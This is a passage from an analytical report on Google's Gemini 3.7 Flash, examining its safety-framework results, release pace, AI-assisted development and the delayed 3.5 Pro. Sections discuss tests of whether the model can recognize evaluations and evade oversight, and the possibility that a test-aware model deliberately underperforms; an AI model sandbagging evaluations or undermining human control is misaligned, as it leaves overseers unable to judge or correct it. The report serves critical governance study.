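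Google therefore sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research group, welcomed the new version's tracked levels in a personal review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But the researcher found that the framework doesn't specify how significant harm differs from severe harm, who can block a release, or when outside experts must be involved.

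The model card places 3.7 Flash below every tracked and critical level. The model's results differ from those of the two earlier models mainly in the CBRN domain.

| Domain | 3.1 Pro (February) | 3.6 Flash (July) | 3.7 Flash (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Below alert threshold | Inferred from 3.1 Pro | At alert threshold |
| Cyberattacks | At alert threshold | Below critical level in extra tests | At alert threshold |
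| Manipulation | Below alert threshold | Inferred from 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold |
| AI research | Below alert threshold | Inferred from 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold |
| Evading oversight | Below an older alert threshold | Inferred from 3.1 Pro | Below tracked level |

### CBRN weapons: how good are Google's reasons?

A model reaches the critical CBRN level if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. To test this, Google had experts try to extract dangerous information from 3.7 Flash in two scenarios. According to Google DeepMind, the experts did modestly better with the model than with the web alone, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios.

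That put the model at the alert threshold. Google said the model was below the critical level because the experts' average scores were modest and it supplied certain details only when an expert explicitly steered it toward them.

The average is weak evidence because the danger comes from the users who get the most out of the model. If eight of ten experts score 3 out of 10 and the other two score 9, the average is only 4.2, even though two people got nearly everything they wanted. The card doesn't give the number of experts, the share who succeeded or the score that would have counted as too high.

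The need for steering is a better reason, because the critical level concerns attackers with limited resources, and someone who doesn't know which details are missing can't ask for them. An expert who extracts a complete answer may also have learned little from it. But a small group with limited resources could still include a trained scientist. Attackers can also try for months and share the prompts that work. Google concedes in the framework that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

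The tracked level covers the same kind of attacker as the critical level but less harm, so a model should normally reach it first. Google defines alert thresholds as only "marginally" below critical levels, so a model at the CBRN alert threshold should be close to the tracked level or past it. Yet Google ruled out the tracked level "with reasonable confidence".

The card's two explanations are also hard to reconcile. Google ruled out the tracked level by saying that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the most important paths to an attack. But it explained the alert by saying that some experts had obtained usable information along the whole path. Both statements could be true if Google tested different scenarios for the two levels, or if it judged the tracked level by what the model offers without expert help. Google doesn't mention either possibility in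 the card.

If 3.7 Flash had reached the tracked level, Google would have had to assess the risk that remained after its safeguards and get internal approval before the release. Under the framework, risk below that level counts as acceptable. Google kept CBRN safeguards anyway, so classifying the model below the tracked level probably changed the formal requirements more than the product.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold in February, even in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each problem. Google judged that the model's information was highly accurate but not complete or detailed enough at critical stages. The change in August is consistent with the newer model's higher scores in biology. Some of the change could also come from the tests, since Google assessed 3.1 Pro under the previous version of the framework.

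### Cyberattacks and the updated safeguards

According to the model card's single line of results on cyberattacks, 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and Google continues to deploy safeguards. A model reaches the critical level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google gives no score or reason for its conclusion.

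Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025, and 3.1 Pro, which had greater cyber abilities, reached it later. The alert is meant to show that a model may be near a critical level. Now that several models in a row have triggered it, readers can learn little from the alert unless Google also publishes how far each model was from that level.

The distance probably shrank over the summer. Google DeepMind listed 3.1 Pro at 12% on DeepSWE and 3.7 Flash at 65.3%. DeepSWE tests ordinary programming rather than hacking, but both require a model to understand a large body of unfamiliar code and work through it in many steps.

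In the launch post, Google announced updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse but did not describe them. Such safeguards can include training the model to refuse, monitoring its inputs and outputs, suspending accounts and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. They are separate from Spark's requests for user approval. The card lists jailbreak resistance as a known limitation that Google is still working to improve, but gives no success rate for jailbreak attempts.

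Google can also restrict who gets a model, as it did in September with the cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash (Constantin, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*). Anyone with a Gemini API account could use 3.7 Flash, so its protection against misuse depended on the model's refusals and Google's monitoring.

### Manipulation

Google tested for manipulation by having people talk one-on-one with Gemini 3.7 Flash and measuring changes in their beliefs and behavior. The model had some influence but stayed below the alert threshold. Google acknowledged that such tests may understate what a model can do, and that someone could use the model on a large scale.

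The card gives no measure of that influence. For 3.1 Pro, Google reported that the model changed beliefs more effectively than a non-AI baseline, with an odds ratio of at most 3.6. If 20 of 100 people changed their minds without AI, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean about 47 did with the model. Google still placed this large effect below the threshold. The critical level requires a model to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and Google calls that level exploratory.

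### AI research

The framework has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Google found that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help. It placed the model below the alert threshold for both levels. The finding agrees with results elsewhere in the card, where the model does well on short coding jobs but fails most Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks.

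Google had reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems scored on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one problem, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro still fell short of the alert threshold, despite beating the human solution on that problem.

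No benchmark can determine whether AI has sped up research at Google, so the framework lets the company use internal evidence. This would include any contribution its models made to the rapid series of Flash releases.

### A model that can recognize a test

Google also tests whether a model could work against the people supervising it. The level Google tracks requires both situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its own situation) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control.

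Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than 3.1 Pro on situational awareness and about as well on stealth. It could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions. The tracked level requires both abilities, so Google's conclusion follows from the failure on stealth. The GovAI reviewer called the definition of this level "notably vague" and wrote that it was unclear which tests would show a model had reached it.

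The finding also matters for the other domains, because a model that recognizes a test could give weaker answers or refuse more often than it would in normal use, and its scores would then understate the danger. Nothing in the card suggests that 3.7 Flash did this, but the card doesn't report a check for it either, so the CBRN and cyber results rest on the assumption that the model tried its best.

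### Everyday content safety

Besides assessing these severe risks, Google runs automated tests of ordinary behavior, such as whether the model produces content that Google's policies forbid. The model cards report only the change in these results from one model to the next, in percentage points.

| Automated test | 3.6 Flash vs. 3.5 Flash | 3.7 Flash vs. 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash vs. 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
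| Violations, text (lower is better) | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Violations, several languages (lower is better) | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Violations, questions about images (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

Google wrote that 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to 3.6 Flash in safety and tone. The changes are small, but the model card omits two figures needed to judge them. The first is 3.6 Flash's violation rate. A rise of 1.17 points would mean about 59% more violations if 3.6 Flash had violated the policies on 2% of the text prompts, but only about 6% more if it had violated them on 20%.

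The number of prompts is also missing. With a starting rate of 5% and 1,000 separate prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so a 1.17-point rise could easily be chance. With 10,000 prompts for each model, the same rise would be almost four standard errors.

A stricter model usually commits fewer violations but refuses more harmless requests. On text, 3.7 Flash committed slightly more violations and also refused slightly more harmless requests. If those changes are real, the model became somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

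Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found the losses "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about the worst content but less informative about the change between the two models, because an answer can violate a policy without being egregious, and false positives should affect both models about equally. A review of flagged answers also can't find violations that the software missed. The cards for 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash contain the same sentence about the review, and none of the four cards gives a count.

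Specialists outside the development team also tried to provoke bad behavior from 3.7 Flash. They found that its content safety was similar to or better than 3.6 Flash's, with no egregious problems in areas the formal policies don't cover. The model met Google's launch requirements for child safety.

On this evidence, "similar" is a fair description of 3.7 Flash, but Google describes changes in its results inconsistently. In July, when multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points, it wrote that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor. In September, when they rose by 5.4 points, Google DeepMind wrote that 3.8 Flash performed similarly overall and had "regressed slightly" in languages other than English. Unjustified refusals rose in all three releases, by about two points in total if the tests were comparable.

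### Which models Google assessed in full

Under the framework, Google fully assesses a new version of a model only when the version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier reasons for considering it safe. Google gave Gemini 3.7 Flash its own assessment, but relied mostly on other models' results for the Flash models before and after it.

For 3.6 Flash, Google relied on the February assessment of 3.1 Pro and added new tests only for cyberattacks. It said 3.6 Flash had no "material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the framework's domains. Yet in the same card, 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench, the machine-learning test. The framework's glossary defines an increase as material only if it could change the conclusion about risk, which makes Google's wording more defensible. A model far below the critical level for AI research can improve a lot without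 changing that conclusion.

Google's inference about 3.6 Flash looks less reliable for CBRN weapons. 3.7 Flash, which was built on 3.6 Flash and came only weeks later, reached an alert threshold that 3.1 Pro had not. Either most of the increase came with 3.7 Flash, or 3.6 Flash was already closer to the threshold than Google had inferred. The model card for 3.6 Flash also covers only critical levels, although the framework had included tracked levels since April.

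Google then used 3.7 Flash as the reference for assessing 3.8 Flash. It wrote that it had found no material increase in the relevant abilities, and that 3.8 Flash was therefore unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level. But 3.7 Flash was already at the alert threshold for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so the safety buffer no longer covered either. In July, Google had responded to an earlier cyber alert by running extra tests on 3.6 Flash. The card for 3.8 Flash mentions no extra tests in either domain.

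### A full report after the launch

In the launch version of the model card, Google DeepMind wrote that the full report on 3.7 Flash would follow "shortly". A later version, still dated August 2026, links to the report, which seems to have appeared between mid-August and early September. According to Google DeepMind's page *Our approach to safety*, these reports contain the full evaluation results and plans for safeguards that the model cards only summarize.

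Publishing a separate report for a Flash model was an improvement. Before the launch, that page listed only one separate report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). Readers who wanted details about 3.1 Pro had to consult the older model's report. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had run the safety tests on 3.1 Pro "but we don't get details".

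When 3.7 Flash went on sale, outside experts could read that it had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but because the report was delayed, they had only a few sentences to help them judge Google's reasons for releasing it. If the report took three weeks, it came out when 3.8 Flash was already replacing 3.7 Flash. The report was still relevant after that, because Google's conclusion about 3.8 Flash depended on the same results.

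Google had drawn much stronger criticism in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google's head of product for Gemini replied that the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the release.

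When the model card for 2.5 Pro eventually appeared, an AI governance expert named Bankston told Fortune that its gaps suggested Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. Bankston also said Google might be holding back finished results until all its users had access to the model. Google published its conclusions for every domain when it launched 3.7 Flash, so there is much less reason for the same suspicion. The August release seems to have drawn no comparable protest.

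The card for 3.7 Flash names no outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has sections on independent testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers resistance to jailbreaks and, for CBRN weapons, the possibility that a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research but reports that AI is automating parts of it. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Argon's safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13.

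## Four Flash models in 106 days

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the third of four general-purpose Flash models that Google released between May 19 and September 2, 2026. The first, 3.5 Flash, came 153 days after Gemini 3 Flash. The next three followed at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days.

| Model | Released | DeepSWE v1.1 | Change that Google emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | 37.0% | Fast work on long agent tasks |
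| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | 48.6% | Fewer tokens and a lower output price |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 65.3% | More effort in planning and tool use |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 73.7% | More reasoning steps and repeated tool calls |

Flash's progress sped up, at least in coding. It gained 11.6 points on DeepSWE in the nine weeks to July 21 and 25.1 points in the six weeks after that. Frequent releases alone wouldn't show faster progress, because a company can publish small improvements as they come or save them up. Releases then slowed. Google's next model in the Flash role, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, came out on November 12, 71 days after 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

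### How a model can improve in three weeks

According to Google DeepMind's model card, 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash. The card refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture, training data, hardware and software. The only technical change listed in the 3.7 Flash card is "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which could describe almost any change to how the model learned to reason.

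Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, code, images, audio and video. This stage gives it most of its knowledge and can take months. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and exercises to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reproduces Google's description of its post-training data as instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. The center gave Google a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

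Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software grades the results, is an important part of post-training for agents. Suppose a model attempts the same bug fix 16 times and four attempts pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each result, so a pass scores +0.75 and a failure −0.25. The training software then adjusts the model to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attempts don't change the model, so trainers need tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

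Training like this can teach a model to read an error message before retrying, or to run the tests before declaring a job finished. Neither habit requires a larger model or new facts. Small gains in reliability also add up over a long job. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 61%. A 16.7-point jump on DeepSWE could therefore come from a much smaller improvement in each step.

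The results for 3.7 Flash fit this explanation. It gained most on long jobs with checkable outcomes, such as coding, business workflows and computer use, and little or nothing on charts and long videos. Its context window and output limit stayed the same. More post-training is therefore the most likely cause, but this is an inference. Google has not published the algorithm, the practice tasks or the amount of computing power used, and it has not said whether a larger model wrote some of the training examples.

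Part of the improvement came from letting the model work longer. Google said 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently", Axios reported, and extra thinking costs money. At its high thinking setting, the model scored four points more than 3.6 Flash on the Intelligence Index. A straight line between 3.7 Flash's medium and high results suggests it would have scored only two or three points more at the older model's cost per task. By this rough estimate, about half of the gain came from a better model and the rest from spending more per task.

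The three weeks between releases may be much shorter than the time Google spent on each model. Google could have started work on 3.7 Flash from an unfinished version of 3.6 Flash, well before July 21. If each set of changes took nine weeks, three teams starting three weeks apart could still deliver a new model every three weeks.

### Why Google could release Flash so often

People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal gave a similar explanation, according to Shao. They said Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several research teams can test different approaches in parallel. The computing power needed for a training experiment is roughly proportional to the model's size. If a Pro model were five times as large as a Flash model, the chips for one Pro experiment could run about five Flash experiments, though Google doesn't publish the actual sizes. A fast model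 also finishes its practice tasks sooner, which shortens each round of reinforcement learning.

The Journal reported that Google had also been giving more of its researchers' time and computing power to Gemini's coding ability since the start of the year. The Information reported that by April Google had a coding "strike team", with cofounder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Brin urged Google DeepMind to turn its models into "primary developers" of code.

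Google also had a commercial reason, because better Flash models let it serve more demanding customers with fewer chips than a Pro model would use. Traffic through its model APIs rose from about 16 billion tokens a minute to 22 billion in a single quarter, and Google said computing power remained scarce. Much of the inside account comes from unnamed people and a leaked memo, but it matches the benchmark results, in which coding was among the areas that improved most.

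### What 3.8 Flash added

Google promised a better model at "the same speed and low cost" as 3.7 Flash in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. The DeepSWE score below comes from Google's launch table, as reported by Agentpedia, and the other percentages come from Google Cloud.

| Test | 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Atlas (software engineering) | 51.9% | 48.0% |
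| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.6% | 60.4% |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| GDP.pdf (expert questions about documents) | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 45.4% | 45.7% |

This was a smaller upgrade than the one in August. With one run per task, the 8.4-point gain on DeepSWE would be about 1.4 standard errors, compared with more than 2.5 for 3.7 Flash. The SWE-Bench Pro score hardly changed. Google's two sets of figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1 give gains of 3.6 and 9.2 points. The best independent evidence of progress comes from Artificial Analysis, which measured a 12-point gain on τ³-Banking and a rise in the Intelligence Index from 56 to 59.

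Google promised the same cost in its announcement, and the price per token did not change, but a task at high thinking cost $0.58 instead of $0.40, or 45% more. Artificial Analysis attributed the increase to 30% more output tokens and more turns in agent tests. The average time per task rose from 2.2 minutes to 2.5. Further down in the same announcement, Google wrote that the model "works harder" and might use more tokens.

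The scores at each thinking level give a better idea of what the extra money bought.

| Thinking level | 3.7 Flash: index score, cost per task | 3.8 Flash: index score, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51, $0.16 | 52, $0.24 |
| Medium | 53, $0.26 | 57, $0.41 |
| High | 56, $0.40 | 59, $0.58 |

On this index, 3.8 Flash was hardly an improvement over 3.7 Flash for customers spending up to about 40 cents a task. At that price, 3.8 Flash at medium thinking scored one point higher than 3.7 Flash at high. At about 25 cents, 3.7 Flash at medium scored slightly higher than 3.8 Flash at low. Customers willing to spend more could get a score from 3.8 Flash that 3.7 Flash couldn't reach.

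3.8 Flash was good value on hard coding tasks. Shao reports that it and Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of their DeepSWE runs, with overlapping margins of error. Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus, even though Flash took more steps and wrote more tokens.

Google attributed part of the progress to cybersecurity training, which benefited both the general model and the restricted version, 3.8 Flash Cyber. Security flaws make good practice tasks because software can often check whether a patch fixes the flaw without breaking the program. Google said its Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from the Cyber version as from the best commercial models, but it did not say how many flaws the team tested.

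### Did Gemini help to build itself?

Google also wrote that "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models" had accelerated the September releases. Shunyu Yao, a Google DeepMind researcher, called 3.8 Flash "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then do the same for their successors.

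In a modest version of such a loop, an agent changes a training setting or the mix of practice tasks, trains a small trial model and tests it. If the score rises, the agent keeps the change and tries another. People could have chosen the goal, the tests and the computing budget, then left the agent to search overnight. Google's sentence could describe that arrangement or one in which agents planned the research themselves.

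Google did not say which model ran the loops, how many of the agents' changes it kept or how much time they saved. Its statement is good evidence that agents worked on developing 3.8 Flash, but it gives little reason to think the model would have arrived much later without them.

Google made no such claim about 3.7 Flash, which it credited to developer feedback and "algorithmic innovations". Shao found the September statement more direct than earlier ones. In May, Google had used the phrase "self-improvement loop" for two agents that built and played a game. In August, it had described a three-agent loop that helped train a robotics model. Similar loops may have contributed to 3.7 Flash, but nothing Google published in August supports that.

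Google's safety tests also make it unlikely that Flash was directing the research. 3.7 Flash couldn't complete a whole research project without human help, and Google DeepMind saw no material increase in 3.8 Flash's relevant abilities. An agent with those limits could still run a well-defined part of the process, and Google may have used a stronger internal model.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites October figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, a period that covers all four Flash releases. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. An engineer may save hours by using an agent, even after correcting it five times.

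Writing code is also only part of making a model. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports Google's claim that developers and agents finished a complex code migration six times as fast as they could have a year earlier. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and all of it becomes six times as fast. The whole project would still take 67% as long (0.6 + 0.4 / 6 ≈ 0.67). The gap between Flash releases shrank to about a third of its earlier length. Faster coding alone probably can't explain that, so the parallel teams and extra computing power must have mattered too.

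In its October report on Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. But in an interview the Financial Times published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the faster release schedule. According to a summary of the interview, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), AI systems helped researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process ran on its own.

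Both statements can be true if AI speeds up many steps while slower ones, such as large training runs, still limit the overall pace. The agents may also have gained more responsibility by November, when Kavukcuoglu said they controlled part of Google DeepMind's computing power and ran their own experiments for the next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). Google did not disclose how large that part was or when a person had to approve an experiment. Kavukcuoglu still described full recursive self-improvement as far away.

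*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a 2025 expert workshop, describes a wider disagreement about such evidence. Some observers see the use of AI in research as a step toward full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The second view fits the evidence from the Flash series better, since people still guided most of the work. Agents that allocate computing power are harder to describe as ordinary tools, but Google disclosed them only after the Flash series had ended.

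### Twenty days to test a model

A company that builds a product on a model has to check that the product still works whenever the model changes. Suppose a team began testing 3.7 Flash on August 13, spent two weeks on tests and one week on fixes, and deployed it on September 3, the day after Google released 3.8 Flash. The team could have kept using 3.7 Flash, but only for 35 days before Google redirected its requests.

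Resellers were under similar pressure. APIYI, which sells access to many companies' models, ran 150 test cases on both 3.8 and 3.7 Flash and found no new faults in 3.8 Flash. A test of that size is a sensible check for obvious faults, but it would miss a fault affecting one request in a hundred 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Such a fault would cause 10,000 failures a month for a customer sending a million requests. APIYI also told customers that switching would not change their costs, but only the list prices stayed the same.

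A model with higher average scores can still do worse on a particular task. In a Google forum thread, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer complained about losing an older Flash-Lite model, the only one that had done a certain task reliably. The developer wrote that Gemini 3 Flash gave invented answers 90% of the time on the same task. This is one person's account of one app, but it illustrates why some companies want to keep a model that already works.

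As long as the old model stays online, a cautious developer can send a small share of requests to the new one and switch back if something goes wrong. EvoLink, another reseller, recommended this for the move from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash, since both models were available at the same price.

Outside evaluators had even less time. Performance tests such as Artificial Analysis's can be ready on launch day if Google gives the tester early access. A careful study of misuse may take weeks, and one that began when 3.7 Flash was released would have described an outdated model by the time the study was published. Its findings would still have been useful, because each Flash model built on the one before, but someone would have had to check which findings applied to the new version.

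Such a check would have been most useful for cybersecurity in September. Google credited cybersecurity training with significant gains in 3.8 Flash, but relied on the August assessment of 3.7 Flash to judge the risk of cyberattacks. That may have been justified, since a model can get better at ordinary programming and at patching flaws without becoming much more useful to attackers. But the model card included no cyber test scores that outsiders could use to judge whether it was.

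Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro listed among its threats AI progress so fast that human oversight and governance can't respond in time. Four Flash releases in a summer are a mild case of this, but they left outsiders very little time to examine each model.

### "Fully supported" for 36 days

When Google released 3.7 Flash, its documentation listed no shutdown date, according to Tech Dev Notes. On September 2, Google called the model "fully supported", and Google Cloud recommended it to business customers who wanted to limit computing costs. Google announced the redirect to 3.8 Flash 36 days later, and it took effect the same day.

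Google's changelog contains no earlier warning, although the company may have contacted customers in other ways. Other models got more notice.

| Model | Google announced the retirement | It took effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18 | June 1 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 26 | March 9 | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8 | October 8 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2 | December 1 | 29 days |
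| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1 | December 15 | 14 days |

Gemini 2.0 Flash went offline, so customers who did nothing lost their service. Google may have thought that a redirect needed less warning. But the cost of running a program set to medium thinking would have risen 58%, from about $0.26 per task to $0.41, without an error message to alert its owner. The owner could cut the cost to about $0.24 by choosing low thinking, but the results would be slightly weaker than those 3.7 Flash had given at medium.

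Google has continued the practice with its newer models. Gemini 4 Argon reached the API on October 13. From December 15, Google will send requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon at the same token rates. As it did with 3.8 Flash, Google warns that the replacement may use more tokens on complex tasks, but this time customers have two weeks to adjust their settings.

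## The missing flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next model in its larger and more expensive line, in June 2026, but apparently never did. Gemini 4 Argon became Google's flagship in October. Until then, customers who wanted a recent general-purpose model from Google had to use Flash.

### From "next month" to "coming soon"

At a press briefing before the I/O conference in May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was already using 3.5 Pro internally and that "it will roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). Google did not release the model in June. In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule, mainly because it did not write code well enough.

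In mid-July, however, Google was only about two weeks past the June deadline. Bloomberg may have been counting from an internal date or from I/O, where many people had expected Google to unveil the model, according to Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026).

On July 21, the day it released 3.6 Flash, Google told Axios that 3.5 Pro was in testing and would be broadly available once it was ready. It gave no new date, but said Gemini 4 was in pre-training. On August 13, Google declined to discuss the fate of 3.5 Pro with Axios. Thurrott's *Google Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash Model* described 3.5 Pro that day as "still nowhere to be seen". Shao reported that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" when 3.8 Flash came out in September.

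Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 6% of its market value in the few days between the Bloomberg report and July 21. The delay may not have caused the drop, but *Gemini 3.7 Flash Launched; Google Still Silent On Delayed Flagship Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that the delay had made investors worry about Google's plans, especially for AI coding.

### Why the model was late

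Google gave no reason for the delay in its July statement. A spokesperson said only that the company was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners, and that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models". The newspapers' more specific explanations come from unnamed sources.

The claim about weak coding has the broadest support. Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former Google employees and other people familiar with the matter. The well-known claim that Google refreshed the model's training data in late June, with results that fell short of expectations, has much less support. According to eWeek, it came from a single source who spoke to Bloomberg.

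According to Shao's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash. That requirement, together with the extra computing needed to change a Pro model, could have kept Google from ever finishing 3.5 Pro. Suppose a Pro candidate in June solved 50% of the tasks on DeepSWE. Compared with Flash's actual scores, it would have been 13 points ahead of 3.5 Flash in June, less than two points ahead of 3.6 Flash by July 21, and 15 points behind 3.7 Flash by August 13. A team that needed two months for each Pro revision would have had to compete with a Flash model that improved every three weeks.

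This would also reconcile the two newspapers' accounts, because the same model could easily have missed an internal coding goal and barely beaten Flash.

Bloomberg's sources also blamed Google's size. Teams in Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, Android and other divisions were building AI coding tools, several layers of managers and other stakeholders took part in preparing each release, and employees competed for computing power. Only the competition for computing power clearly hurts a large model more than a small one. The other problems should have slowed Flash too, yet Google released Flash models faster than ever.

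Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, mentions the loss of two senior researchers alongside the delay but doesn't say that it caused the delay. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI and that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, went to Anthropic.

Pichai publicly gave another likely reason, though he didn't present it as an explanation for the delay. In late July, 9to5Google (2026) quoted him as saying that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", that Google was already training Gemini 4, and that it was putting much of its computing power and effort into that work. Any chips Google used to repair 3.5 Pro were unavailable for its successor. If the repairs had taken until autumn, 3.5 Pro would have been the flagship for only a few weeks.

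### A new head for Google DeepMind

Google changed the leadership of its AI lab on August 5, eight days before it released 3.7 Flash. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind, gave up the title of chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

Kavukcuoglu's new post is senior vice president, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Kavukcuoglu did not take over the title of chief executive but remained Google's chief AI architect. The job covers Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with developers, so one person was now in charge of both the models and two of the main ways they reach users.

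On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to cofound Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is an investor. Its shares fell about 5% on the day's news.

It is unclear whether Hassabis lost the job because of the delay. Nolan describes the restructuring as following model delays and high-profile departures, but also as formalizing a move Hassabis had already begun, away from daily management and toward long-term strategy and science. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also found competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back.

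The change of leadership almost certainly came too late to affect 3.7 Flash, since Google would have needed more than eight days to train and test the model. Kavukcuoglu's work with Google's coding team, which had begun by April, is more relevant.

### Did Flash fill a gap or follow demand?

One view of the August launch is that Google improved Flash because it had nothing better to offer. Its newest Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from February, and the Pro model it had promised for June was not ready. The other view is that Google focused on where demand was growing and scarce computing power could serve the most customers.

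Google clearly did not plan the gap. Pichai had promised 3.5 Pro to everyone, and the company was still testing it with partners in July and advertising it on its website in September. If Google had deliberately chosen Flash over Pro, it would have had little reason to keep promising Pro.

Pichai's account of Google's priorities also counts against the idea that demand came first. Asked how Google divided its AI chips between its own needs and those of customers, he said the "first priority" was to allocate what the company needed to compete at the frontier. Google also offered 3.7 Flash at half price, which it probably wouldn't have done if a shortage of chips had been its main concern in August. It seems to have worried more about losing developers to other companies.

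The best evidence is that once Google had larger models ready in the autumn, it released Argon and Carbon before Hydrogen, the successor to Flash. Demand made it worthwhile for Google to improve Flash so often, but the whole Gemini line had to rely on those improvements for a summer because 3.5 Pro failed.

### What 3.7 Flash could replace

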